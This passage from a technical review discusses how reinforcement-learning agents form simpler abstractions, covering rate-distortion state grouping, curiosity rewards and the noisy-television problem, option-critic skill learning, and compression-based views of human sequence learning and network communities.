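
*S* is the concrete state and *S̄* the abstract one. The first term, the rate, is the number of bits that *S̄* carries about *S*. The second term, the average distortion, is the average error caused by replacing *S* with *S̄*. The number β sets how many bits the agent will use to remove one unit of error. At β = 0, errors don't count, and the best choice is a single group. As β rises, the agent keeps more distinctions between states.

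If an agent spends equal time in the six states of the two-room domain, specifying its state takes 2.58 bits and specifying its room takes 1 bit. But specifying the group takes 1 bit under any of the ten ways to divide six states into two groups of three, so the rate does not depend on which states each group contains. A limit on bits therefore determines how much the agent discards. What it keeps depends on the error measure, which, as Abel notes following earlier work on compression, decides which information counts as relevant.

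*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives an example in which the grouping that requires less information leads to a lower average value. Four states form a loop, and the agent earns a reward in states 1 and 3. It can move either way or stay, but it can know the answer to only one yes-or-no question about its state. If it knows whether the state's number is even, it can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones, for an average value of 9.5. If it knows only whether the number is divisible by 3, it must treat states 1, 2 and 4 alike, and the average falls to 9.1. When all four states are equally common, knowing whether the number is even takes 1 bit, and knowing whether it is divisible by 3 takes 0.81 bits.

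Raman and colleagues use the same idea to build agents whose decisions people can follow. Each agent describes its situation with a short list of concepts, such as whether a ball is moving left, and uses only those concepts to choose actions. Their algorithm takes the action values of a trained agent and selects concepts that separate states where those values differ. They compared it with three other methods of selecting a quarter of the available concepts. One of these methods favored concepts that were true about as often as false, which are the concepts that individually carry the most bits.

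When the agent could detect every concept perfectly, their algorithm gave the best results in four of five environments. Its reward was 159 per cent higher than the best alternative's in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and 44 per cent higher in a simulation of insulin dosing, but only 5 per cent higher in the video game *Boxing*. It did poorly in *Pong*. On a standard task of identifying birds from photographs, which involves no sequence of decisions, it selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that researchers had chosen by hand. The method based on bits selected the same concepts, because it favours those that vary most, and in this task those were also the best predictors of species.

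### Copying an expert with fewer states

Abel and co-authors brought rate-distortion theory to state abstraction in 2019, in a setting where the agent learns from an expert. Abel's thesis describes their method, DIBS, which looks for a low value of

$$H(S_\phi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid \phi(s))\big)\Big]$$

*H*(*S*_φ) is the entropy of the abstract states, which equals the rate when every state belongs to exactly one group. The error measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy π_E and the agent's policy π_φ. It is zero where both policies choose each action with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. This divergence is averaged over the states the expert visits, so mistakes in states the expert rarely visits have little effect.

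DIBS alternates between two steps. It assigns each state to the group whose policy best matches the expert's behaviour there, with a bonus for groups that are already common. It then sets each group's policy to the expert's average behaviour in that group. The procedure always converges, but the solution may be only a local optimum.

Abel tested DIBS in a four-room grid with the goal in one corner and an expert that took a random action 5 per cent of the time. With β = 0, DIBS put every state in one group, and the agent's average value was about 0.45 below the expert's. Two groups were enough for the agent to perform nearly as well as the expert. At β = 1 there were four groups, which roughly matched the directions in which the expert moved, such as "up" and "right", rather than the four rooms. Higher values of β added more groups without improving the policy.

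The groups changed when Abel required a single abstraction to serve four tasks, with a goal in each corner. States could share a group only if they shared one in all four tasks. At β = 10, large patches of neighbouring squares remained grouped, including one in the middle of a room. The walls were the same in both experiments, so the patches came from the larger set of tasks.

Abel then gave the groups from the single task to a Q-learning agent. Within 100 episodes, it learned best with the groups from β = 1 and more slowly with coarser or finer ones. After 1,000 episodes, an agent without groups had overtaken all the others, because it could still improve in ways that the groups ruled out.

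The method needs an expert to form the agent's abstractions, but it doesn't explain where the expert's knowledge came from. It is better evidence of how few distinctions an agent needs to behave well than of how a learner could discover those distinctions.

### Refining the groups during learning

Rosas replaces the expert with a bisimulation metric and lets the level of detail change as the agent learns. The abstraction also groups actions. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is on the ground, and the left leg when the right one is. An abstraction of states alone can't group these two actions, even though they play the same role.

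The method rests on a bound on how wrong the agent's values can be:

$$\max_s \big|\hat V(s) - V^*(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\bar s}\big|(\bar{\mathcal T}\bar V)(\bar s) - \bar V(\bar s)\big|}_{\text{learning error}} + \underbrace{\Delta}_{\text{abstraction error}}\Big]$$

Here *V̄* holds the values of the abstract states, and *V̂* gives each concrete state the value of its abstract state, or an average if it belongs to several. The learning error is the largest change that one more round of updates, written as 𝒯̄, would make to the abstract values. The abstraction error Δ is the largest average distance between any state and the states the abstraction may substitute for it. To measure that distance, Rosas compares each action with its closest counterpart in the other state, so the two actions don't need the same name. Practice reduces the learning error but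 not the abstraction error.

With γ = 0.95, the factor in front of the brackets is 20. If the abstraction error is 0.02 and the learning error starts at 0.2, the bound starts at 4.4. When the learning error has fallen to 0.02, the bound is 0.8, and half of it comes from the abstraction error. Further practice with the same groups could reduce the bound to 0.4 at best. Rosas's rule is therefore to start with a coarse abstraction and refine it as soon as the learning error falls to the level of the abstraction error.

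To obtain a range of abstractions from coarse to fine, Rosas minimises

$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta$$

The first term counts the bits kept about the state. The second counts the further bits that the abstract action *Ā* carries about the concrete state and action, and λ sets their price. In the experiments λ is 1, so both kinds of bit cost the same. The last term is the average distance between a state-action pair and the one that represents it. The resolution parameter β has the same role as before, and the agent raises it step by step:

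1. It computes the distances between all state-action pairs.
2. It finds the best abstraction for a small β.
3. It updates its values within that abstraction until the learning error is as small as the average distance.
4. It moves to a higher β, carries its values over, and continues.

A state can belong mostly to one group and partly to another. If each state must belong to exactly one group and the error must be zero, the method reduces to exact model reduction, or to a version of it called an MDP homomorphism, which can also match actions with different names.

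Rosas tested the rule in three small domains. In Four Rooms, the state consists of the agent's position and which of four goals is active. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drops them off. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key to get through a locked door. The table shows the size of the first adaptive abstraction that gave optimal performance in each domain, as a fraction of the original number of state-action pairs.

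| Domain | Original pairs | Model reduction | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive | Adaptive, states × actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 × 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 × 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 × 0.357 |

Exact model reduction merged no states in any of the three. The adaptive method could discard more because it tolerates errors in value that don't change the best action. The comparison somewhat overstates the adaptive method's advantage, however, because Rosas converts its bits into an effective number of pairs, counting *n* bits as 2*ⁿ*, which discounts rarely used groups.

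The last column shows what kind of detail could be dropped in each domain. In Four Rooms it was mostly distinctions between states, while in Taxi it was mostly distinctions between actions, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places. The agent also needed relatively fine abstractions to perform well in Taxi, but did well at intermediate settings in the other two domains.

A fourth test used a ring of two to seven computers, each more likely to fail when its neighbours were down. The agent could restart one computer at each step. As the ring grew, the abstraction that reached 99 per cent of full performance kept a smaller fraction of the original information. On average, it carried 0.97 bits about how many computers were down and 1.20 bits about the local patterns of working and failed computers around the ring. The abstract action carried more information about the condition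 of the computers around the one being restarted (0.43 bits) than about which computer was being restarted (0.29 bits).

The experiments switch abstractions based on the average error, but the bound uses the worst-case error. Even when every state has equal weight, the worst-case error can be as large as the average multiplied by the number of states, which is 416 in Four Rooms. The agent also knew all the transitions and rewards from the start and used them to compute the distances. With that knowledge, it could have solved these small problems directly. Rosas presents the work as a proof of principle and suggests estimating both errors from experience as the next step. The paper opens with infants, who seem to learn a coarse version of walking before they refine it, but leaves open whether they follow any such rule for switching abstractions.

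### One budget for several tasks

Rosas's agent can add detail whenever it needs to. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (2025), Turner, Arumugam and colleagues at Princeton asked what happens when the number of bits has a fixed upper limit and the agent has more than one task. Like Abel, they measure error as divergence from a reference policy, in this case the optimal one.

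In the simplest example, an agent stands on a line with a reward on each side. If both rewards were on the right, it could collect them by always moving right, and would need no information about its state. With one on each side, it has to turn around, which takes 1 bit of information about its state. An agent with less capacity has to choose one direction and give up the reward on the other side.

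Turner and colleagues used a three-by-three grid for their main calculations. The agent starts in the centre, and a goal appears in one of two places. The agent's state includes the goal's location. They define the complexity of a pair of tasks, one for each goal location, as the smallest number of bits that allows optimal behaviour. Goals in opposite corners were the most complex of the six arrangements they tried, because the two tasks require conflicting moves and more than one step.

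When one goal was closer than the other, the best policy under a tight limit on capacity favoured the closer goal, and did so more strongly if that goal also appeared 70 per cent of the time. When the two goals were equally easy to reach and equally common, the best policy hedged instead of specialising. For instance, with goals at the middle of opposite edges, the agent headed for each with probability one half, wherever the goal actually was.

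Complexity alone didn't predict how much a limit on information would reduce performance. When the goals were on opposite edges, the agent needed little more than 1 bit, enough to determine whether to go up or down, but its performance collapsed below that level. Goals in adjacent corners required more information, yet an agent with very little capacity did better on them because the routes to both corners share a move. Whether two states can be grouped without losing much performance therefore depends on how much the actions they require overlap, and moving a goal can change that overlap even if the grid's connections stay the same.

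## Curiosity and jointly learned skills as forms of simplicity

Thrun and Schwartz penalise every stored byte and Rosas penalises every bit of information, so their agents clearly optimise for simplicity, among other things. Ho and colleagues also use curiosity-driven learning and option-critic to illustrate representational simplicity. In curiosity-driven learning, an agent rewards itself for certain kinds of new experience. Option-critic learns skills, and when to use them, from the domain's reward. Neither method has an obvious penalty for complexity, so one has to check the formulas to see whether they favour simplicity.

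### Reward for a better compressor

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores its entire history of observations and actions and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces it. Let *C*(*p*, *h*) be the number of bits that program *p* needs to encode the history *h*, including the bits for *p* itself. When the agent finds a better program, it receives the reward

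$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

The agent has to test both programs on the same history. Otherwise it would lose reward just for having seen more, since a longer history takes more bits.

Suppose an agent has stored the six routes from the earlier example action by action, in 72 bits. If it then discovers the sequence M, its record shrinks to 51.8 bits, and it receives a reward of 20.2 for the bits saved. It receives no reward for encountering M again, because it already has a name for it.

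Schmidhuber gives two examples of boring experience. An agent sitting in the dark soon can't compress its history any further, and an agent watching white noise can't compress its history at all. Neither makes progress in compression, so neither gets a reward. An agent gets the most reward from regularities that it hasn't found yet but is able to find.

The pressure to compress links simplicity directly to abstraction. If something recurs often, the program can save bits by creating an internal symbol for it. Schmidhuber's example is daylight, which an agent can describe once and then refer to every morning. The reward leads the agent to places where it can create more of these symbols.

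However, the scheme is hard to carry out. No general method can find the shortest program for a given history, and testing each new program on a lifetime of data takes so long that the reward may arrive well after the actions that earned it. Most working systems therefore reward something easier to measure.

### Surprise and rarity

Schmidhuber's own first curious agents, from 1990, earned rewards in proportion to the errors of a network that predicted their next observation. When the model gives probabilities, the usual version of this reward is the surprisal,

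$$r = -\log p(s' \mid s, a)$$

An observation to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 earns 3 bits. For images, researchers often use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) measures this distance between learned features φ instead of pixels:

$$r \propto \big\|\hat\varphi(s') - \varphi(s')\big\|^2$$

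The agent learns these features by identifying its action from two successive observations, a task that Wayfarer also uses. This task shapes the agent's abstraction, and the curiosity reward only uses the result.

Count-based bonuses reward rarity. If an agent has visited state *s* a total of *N*(*s*) times, a common choice is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

An agent that learns from images hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice, so *N* would nearly always be zero or one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces it with a pseudo-count, which comes from a model that assigns a probability to every observation. Let ρ be the probability of an observation just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model worked like a table in which this observation made up *N̂* of *n̂* entries, then ρ would be *N̂*/*n̂* and ρ′ would be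 (*N̂* + 1)/(*n̂* + 1). Solving these two equations gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If training raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.12, the pseudo-count is 4.4 and the bonus is 0.48. If it raises the probability only to 0.101, the pseudo-count is about 90 and the bonus is 0.11. The bonus is larger when one observation changes the model more, which is why the 2016 paper calls counting and intrinsic motivation "two sides of the same coin". *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reports that agents with these bonuses made substantial progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

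Both kinds of reward depend on a learned model, but neither includes the length of that model or of the agent's history. The two-room domain, for example, has only 14 possible moves, counting each direction separately. Once the agent has learned the result of each move, its prediction error is zero whether or not it has grouped the states into rooms. A compression-progress agent could still earn reward by finding a shorter way to write down the same 14 moves, perhaps by grouping the states.

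### The noisy television

Prediction error is a poor reward for exploration when some of the error can never be eliminated. Researchers illustrate this with a television that shows static. An agent can't predict the next picture however long it watches, so the reward keeps it in front of the screen.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state the problem exactly. Let θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know about how its environment works, and *hₜ* for its history so far. For a model that makes the best possible predictions from that history, the expected surprisal is

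$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)\big] = \underbrace{I(s_t; \theta \mid h_t)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{H(s_t \mid h_t, \theta)}_{\text{noise}}$$

The first term is what the agent expects to learn about θ, and it shrinks as the agent learns. The second, the noise term, is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew θ perfectly. If a television shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures at each step, the noise term is 10 bits every time. A corridor that might turn left or right gives 1 bit of surprise on the first visit and none after that, so an agent that seeks surprise should choose the television over the corridor.

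Count-based bonuses can fail in much the same way, because an agent that sees a slightly different picture every time keeps seeing rare things.

Schmidhuber's remedy, from 1991, was to reward improvement in the predictor instead of its errors. In its simplest form, this learning-progress reward is

$$r = \log p(s_t \mid \hat\theta_{\text{after}}) - \log p(s_t \mid \hat\theta_{\text{before}})$$

Here θ̂ stands for the model's parameters before and after training on the observation. Static should give no reward on average, since training on one random picture doesn't help the model predict the next.

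But the formula uses the model's performance on the picture it has just trained on, so a large network could memorise that picture and appear to have made progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, note that compression progress includes the size of the model, which learning progress leaves out. Memorising a random picture then gains nothing, because it adds about as many bits to the model as it saves on the data.

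How an agent measures its progress also affects what it chooses to learn. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) consider an agent that can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one after another without ever learning the fourth. If the reward is the number of bits learned, the first choice earns 4 and the second earns 3. If the reward is instead the total change in the probabilities the agent assigns to the 16 possible combinations of bits, learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 per step, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less.

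The main example from Viteri and colleagues shows that better learning wouldn't stop an agent from being attracted to noise. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that shows random digits and colours. It already knows the probabilities behind the display, so watching it teaches nothing. Viteri and colleagues work out the best policy for each reward. With surprisal, the agent always chooses the display, whatever its discount factor. With a count-based bonus, it chooses the display whenever the bonus covers at least 64 steps. With information gain and any discount factor below 1, it chooses to find out about the alarm.

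In another of their examples, an agent that maximizes compression progress also misses information it could have had, at least if the language for its descriptions is fixed in advance.

### Measuring progress in practice

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several of these rewards in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half has a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed patterns. The table gives the average error over five runs.

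| Reward | Error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using the pattern | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, using the position | 2.22 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |

Guessing grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent with the prediction-error reward had learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Rewarding one-step progress worked far better, but still worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in the reward, because a single observation gives only a rough estimate of how much the model has improved.

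Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain in each place once the model has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus that estimate. It is easier to learn how predictable a place is than what it looks like, and the critic came within 5 per cent of the true noise level after 400 steps. The agent spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random moves. Random moves are a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the method in larger domains.

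In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also steady the measurement with a second network, which predicts how large the model's error would have been before its latest update. They tested it on a car in a valley, and in one version gave the agent an extra control that replaced its observations with random numbers. Without that control, their agent visited 77 per cent of the possible combinations of position and speed, while an agent using curiosity based on action-predicting features visited 91 per cent. With the control, the figures were 67 and 13 per cent, and an agent rewarded for disagreement between several models reached 61 per cent, too close to 67 to separate the two over five runs. Rewarding progress may therefore reduce exploration in a predictable domain and help only when there is noise to avoid.

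An agent's own turning can be a source of noise, just as a television can. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) trained agents to find a goal in mazes of two to six rooms. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it can't predict what will come into view when it turns. Turning is also one of the easiest actions to identify from two successive views, so the action-predicting features keep exactly the information that the model can't predict. Agents with the 2017 form of curiosity spent more of their time turning as the mazes grew, and with six rooms they did hardly better than agents without curiosity.

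Blad and colleagues kept the same features but changed the reward to measure how strongly an observation pushes the model's parameters in the directions they have recently been moving. Random errors push in all directions and mostly cancel out. With this reward, the agents still solved the six-room maze. However, the method doesn't separate useful learning from memorisation, as a reward that counted the size of the model would.

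Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of a sequence model's predictions can equal information gain on average in every MDP. But when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in choosing which experiment to run next, a reward based on how much an observation improves later predictions approaches information gain over long sequences.

Another difficulty is that an agent must decide where to spend its learning effort before it can measure the progress that effort brings. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress can guide this choice. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in three simple kinds of computer program. A curious agent would then do well to give up on a subject in which it has stopped making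 progress.

All these experiments measure prediction error, coverage or score, and none measures how the agents group states. They therefore support using progress to guide exploration but provide little evidence about abstraction. Ho and colleagues describe curiosity as a compact model in competition with a drive for new experience, which fits Schmidhuber's compressor well. But they also cite the prediction-error and count-based methods, which don't require the model to be compact. Curiosity determines which data the agent collects, while the form of its abstractions depends on how it trains the model.

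### How option-critic learns its skills

Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced option-critic in 2017. The designer chooses the number of options, and the agent jointly learns a policy for choosing among the options, a policy π_ω for each option ω, and the probability β_ω(*s*) that the option stops on reaching state *s*.

The agent also needs estimates of value. Let *Q*_Ω(*s*, ω) be the value of following option ω from state *s*, and *V*_Ω(*s*) the value of choosing a new option there. The value of taking action *a* while following ω is

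$$Q_U(s,\omega,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\,Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V_\Omega(s')\Big]$$

The bracket covers the two things that can happen in the next state: the option continues, or it stops and the agent chooses again. After each move, the agent adjusts the parameters θ of the option's policy and the parameters ϑ of its stopping rule:

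$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\; Q_U(s,\omega,a)$$

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha_2 \nabla_\vartheta \beta_\omega(s')\,\big[Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s')\big]$$

where α₁ and α₂ set the size of the adjustments. The first update makes actions with high values more likely. The second compares carrying on with choosing again. If an option reaches state 3 of the two-room domain, where carrying on is worth 0.6 and choosing again is worth 0.7, the bracket is −0.1 and the option becomes more likely to stop there. If carrying on were worth 0.8, it would become less likely to stop.

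These updates use only expected rewards, not the number of options, how long they last or how many bits it would take to describe them. Bacon, Harb and Precup found that in a grid of four rooms, the options were more likely to stop near doorways. A method can therefore produce skills that fit the layout without a search for bottlenecks or a preference for simplicity.

### Two ways to collapse

Reward alone isn't enough to distinguish a useful set of options from a useless one. As Klissarov and colleagues note, single actions can always express an optimal policy, and so can one option that contains the whole solution. Suppose the agent starts in state 1, earns a reward of 1 on reaching state 5, and discounts by 0.9 per step. The table compares three sets of options that all produce the route 1–3–4–5. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.05, discounted like the reward, each time the agent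 changes options on the way.

| Options | Changes of option | Value | Value after switching costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option at every step | 2 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| One option to reach state 4, another to reach state 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| One option for the whole route | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Without the cost, all three are equally good, so the outcome depends on how learning happens to go. The stopping rule pushes the agent towards single steps. If the agent always takes the best option when it chooses again, then *V*_Ω is the highest of the option values and *Q*_Ω − *V*_Ω can never be positive, so the update can never make an option less likely to stop, only more likely. Chance can push the agent the other way, because an option that happens to do slightly better early on gets chosen more often, receives more training and improves further, until the agent hardly uses the rest.

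Harb, Bacon, Klissarov and Precup added a price for switching in 2018, which they called a deliberation cost. With a cost of η, the bracket in the stopping rule becomes

$$Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s') + \eta$$

An option now tends to stop only if choosing again is better by more than η. In the earlier example, where the difference was 0.1, the option would still stop in state 3 if η were 0.05, but would continue if η were 0.15.

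A switching cost is a kind of simplicity measure, since it favours behaviour that takes few decisions to describe. But it also favours using a single option for everything, as the last column of the table shows. LOVE's measure of message length has the same weakness.

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a different stopping rule in *The Termination Critic*, and they justified it explicitly by how compactly one can encode an option. They train each option to end in a predictable place, which means a low value of

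$$H(X_\omega) = -\sum_{x} P_\omega(x) \log P_\omega(x)$$

where *P*_ω(*x*) is the probability that the option ends in state *x*, averaged over the states where it may start. In the two-room domain, an option that always walks to state 3 has an entropy of 0 bits. An option that makes one random move from a random state has an entropy of 2.55 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58. The rule therefore works against single steps, and it favours options with a definite destination.

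A single option for the whole route also passes this test, because it always ends at the goal, so the agent needs a reason to keep using several. One way to provide a reason is to vary the goal. If the goal is sometimes state 2 and sometimes state 5, and the options can't see which, no single option can serve both. Another way is to restrict where each option may start, as Khetarpal and colleagues did in 2020 by having the agent learn which states each option suits.

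Ho and colleagues credit option-critic's success on new tasks to a bias towards simplicity. Sharing a few options among many situations could well have that effect. In the original method, however, the limits on complexity are the number of options and the size of the networks, which the designer sets before learning begins. Within those limits, reward determines which options form.

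## Where connectivity and simplicity agree and where they differ

A learner that tries to save memory or shorten a record can form abstractions that match the well-connected regions of a domain, even if its objective doesn't refer to regions. In that case, simplicity and connectivity lead to the same abstraction. Whether they agree depends on what the learner is trying to keep, and the two-room domain is large enough to show both agreement and disagreement.

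### How a cheap memory finds the rooms

*Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory* (Lynn, Kahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that watches a sequence of states and counts how often one state follows another. To update the right count, it must recall which state came just before the current one, but it sometimes recalls a state from Δ*t* steps too far back, with probability *P*(Δ*t*).

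Precise recall is costly. The model measures inaccuracy by the average size of the slip and complexity by how concentrated *P* is, which is its entropy *H*(*P*) with a minus sign. The learner settles on the distribution that minimises

$$\beta \sum_{\Delta t} P(\Delta t)\,\Delta t \;-\; H(P)$$

where β sets how much accuracy matters compared with effort. The solution falls off exponentially:

$$P(\Delta t) = (1-\eta)\,\eta^{\Delta t}, \qquad \eta = e^{-\beta}$$

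With η = 0.5, the learner recalls the right state half the time, the one before it a quarter of the time, and so on.

A slip of Δ*t* steps makes the learner count a journey of Δ*t* + 1 steps as a single transition. If **A** holds the true one-step probabilities, the learner's expectations after a long sequence approach

$$\hat{\mathbf{A}} = \sum_{\Delta t=0}^{\infty} (1-\eta)\,\eta^{\Delta t}\,\mathbf{A}^{\Delta t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{A}\,(\mathbf{I}-\eta\mathbf{A})^{-1}$$

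The last factor is the successor representation, with η in place of the discount factor γ. *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network* (Benjamin, Fló and colleagues, 2023), which tested the memory model with sequences of sounds, treats it and the successor representation as the same model with a different constant. Strictly, the successor representation also counts the visit to the starting state, which the memory model leaves out.

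For a random walk through the two rooms with η = 0.5, a learner in state 3 has these expectations about the next state:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected probability | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The learner underestimates the probability of all three possible moves, and most of all the move through the door. A two-step walk from state 3 can end in state 1, by way of state 2, but never in state 4. One-step slips therefore raise the learner's expectation of state 1 but not of state 4.

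The eigenvectors show the same effect across the whole domain. **Â** has the same eigenvectors as **A**, but each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − η)λ/(1 − ηλ). The eigenvalue for the eigenvector that separates the rooms falls only from 0.80 to 0.66. The next strongest eigenvalue, which is negative, shrinks in magnitude from 0.63 to 0.24, so memory errors blur the fine detail but leave the rooms fairly clear.

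This no longer holds when the learner makes too many errors. At η = 0.9, a learner in state 3 expects state 4 with probability 0.20 and state 1 with probability 0.18. States 3 and 4 have more connections than the others, so they come up more often, and a learner with a very poor memory mostly expects common states.

### Reaction times in clusters and lattices

Lynn and colleagues avoided that complication in their experiments by giving every state four neighbours, each equally likely to come next. A state was a row of five squares on a screen, with one or two outlined in red, and people pressed the matching keys. Each sequence was 1,500 states long, drawn from 15 possible states. The states formed three clusters of five in one graph and a three-by-five lattice with opposite sides joined in the other.

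People responded 35 milliseconds faster to transitions within a cluster than to transitions between clusters. They were also 23 milliseconds faster overall in the clustered graph than in the lattice. A learner with perfect recall would show neither difference, because every transition had a probability of 0.25. The memory model predicts both differences. At moderate error rates, the probability it assigns to a transition within a cluster is over 1.6 times the probability it assigns to one between clusters.

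People also respond faster to things they have seen recently, and a random walk often returns to states in the same cluster. As a control, another group saw some stretches in which each state appeared exactly once. The cluster effect remained, at 36 milliseconds. In a third experiment, people saw some transitions that the graph did not allow. They had never seen these transitions before, yet they responded 28 milliseconds more slowly to jumps that covered a longer distance in the graph.

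The fitted memory errors varied a lot from person to person. Of 358 sequences, 40 were consistent with a learner who had perfect recall and 73 with a learner who knew nothing about the graph. The other 245 gave an average β of 0.30, or an η of about 0.74. A separate test measured memory errors directly by asking people whether a letter matched one from a few places earlier. These errors did fall off exponentially with distance, with a β of 0.32.

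The averages match closely, but the correlation between individuals' two estimates of β was only 0.28, so a person's memory errors weakly predict that person's expectations. In the stretches where each state appeared once, a model based on one-step counts fitted better than the memory model after accounting for the number of parameters.

The formula creates another problem of interpretation, because a learner that deliberately predicts several steps ahead would form nearly the same expectations as one that mixes up its memories of recent events. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2020 study, uses reaction times to investigate how people learn a successor representation. The letter test supports memory errors as one source of the blur, but doesn't show that they are the only source. When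 simplicity and connectivity lead to the same expectations, we can't tell from those expectations which one produced them.

### A shorter code for a random walk

Rosvall, Axelsson and Bergstrom (2009), in *The map equation*, derive well-connected groups from a communication problem. A sender must report a random walker's position after every step, using as few bits as possible. With a single codebook, every state has its own codeword, and the states visited most often get the shortest ones. In the two-room domain, the walker spends 3/14 of its time in each of states 3 and 4, and 2/14 in each of the others, so the best single codebook needs an average of 2.56 bits per step.

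The sender can also give each room its own codebook, so that both rooms use the same short codewords. This requires an extra codeword in each room for leaving it, and an index codebook for naming the room that comes next. For a division M of the states into *m* groups, the shortest possible average length is

$$L(\mathsf{M}) = q\,H(\mathcal{Q}) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\,H(\mathcal{P}_i)$$

Here *q* is the chance that the walker changes groups on a given step, and *H*(𝒬) is the entropy of the index codebook. The sender uses the codebook of group *i* at rate *pᵢ*, which counts uses of the codeword for leaving the group, and *H*(𝒫ᵢ) is that codebook's entropy.

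For the two rooms, the calculation has two parts:

- The walker changes rooms on one step in seven. Naming one of two rooms takes 1 bit, so the index costs 0.14 bits per step.
- Each room's codebook has four entries, for its two corners, its door state and the exit, which the sender uses in the proportions 2 : 2 : 3 : 1. They average 1.91 bits. The sender needs 8/7 of these codewords per step, which costs 2.18 bits.

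The total is 2.32 bits, about 9 per cent less than with a single codebook. The saving grows with the size of the network. In an example with 25 nodes, Rosvall and colleagues used four groups to reduce the average from 4.53 to 3.09 bits per step. More groups would make the message longer, because the sender would have to consult the index too often.

A search for the shortest code thus finds the rooms without any rule about cuts or bottlenecks, but only among codes that divide the states into groups and reuse one codebook throughout each group. The receiver always knows where the walker just was, so the sender could instead keep a separate codebook for each state, listing only that state's neighbours. This code takes 1.25 bits per step and does not represent rooms. Its codebooks contain 14 entries, compared with ten for the code with two rooms and six for the single codebook, but the map equation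 does not count codebook entries.

### Near and alike

Both derivations favour grouping states that follow one another closely in time. Grouping states that play the same role in the domain can also simplify it. States 1 and 5 are far apart, but each is a corner of a room, next to one other corner and one door state.

Scholkemper and Schaub (2023), in *An Optimization-based Approach To Node Role Discovery in Networks*, distinguish communities, whose members are densely connected to one another, from roles, which nodes can share even if no path joins them. They define exact roles using an equitable partition, a grouping in which any two members of a group have the same number of neighbours in every group. A standard algorithm finds the coarsest such partition by starting with all the nodes in one group and splitting any group whose members differ in these counts.

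In the two-room domain, the algorithm needs only one split. States 3 and 4 have three neighbours and the others have two, so the groups become the corners {1, 2, 5, 6} and the doors {3, 4}. Each corner has one corner neighbour and one door neighbour, and each door has two corner neighbours and one door neighbour. The algorithm stops because the states within each group have the same number of neighbours in each group.

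To use this grouping, an agent has to match actions with different names, as in the walking example from Rosas. "Go to 3" in state 1 corresponds to "go to 4" in state 5, since both lead from a corner to the door.

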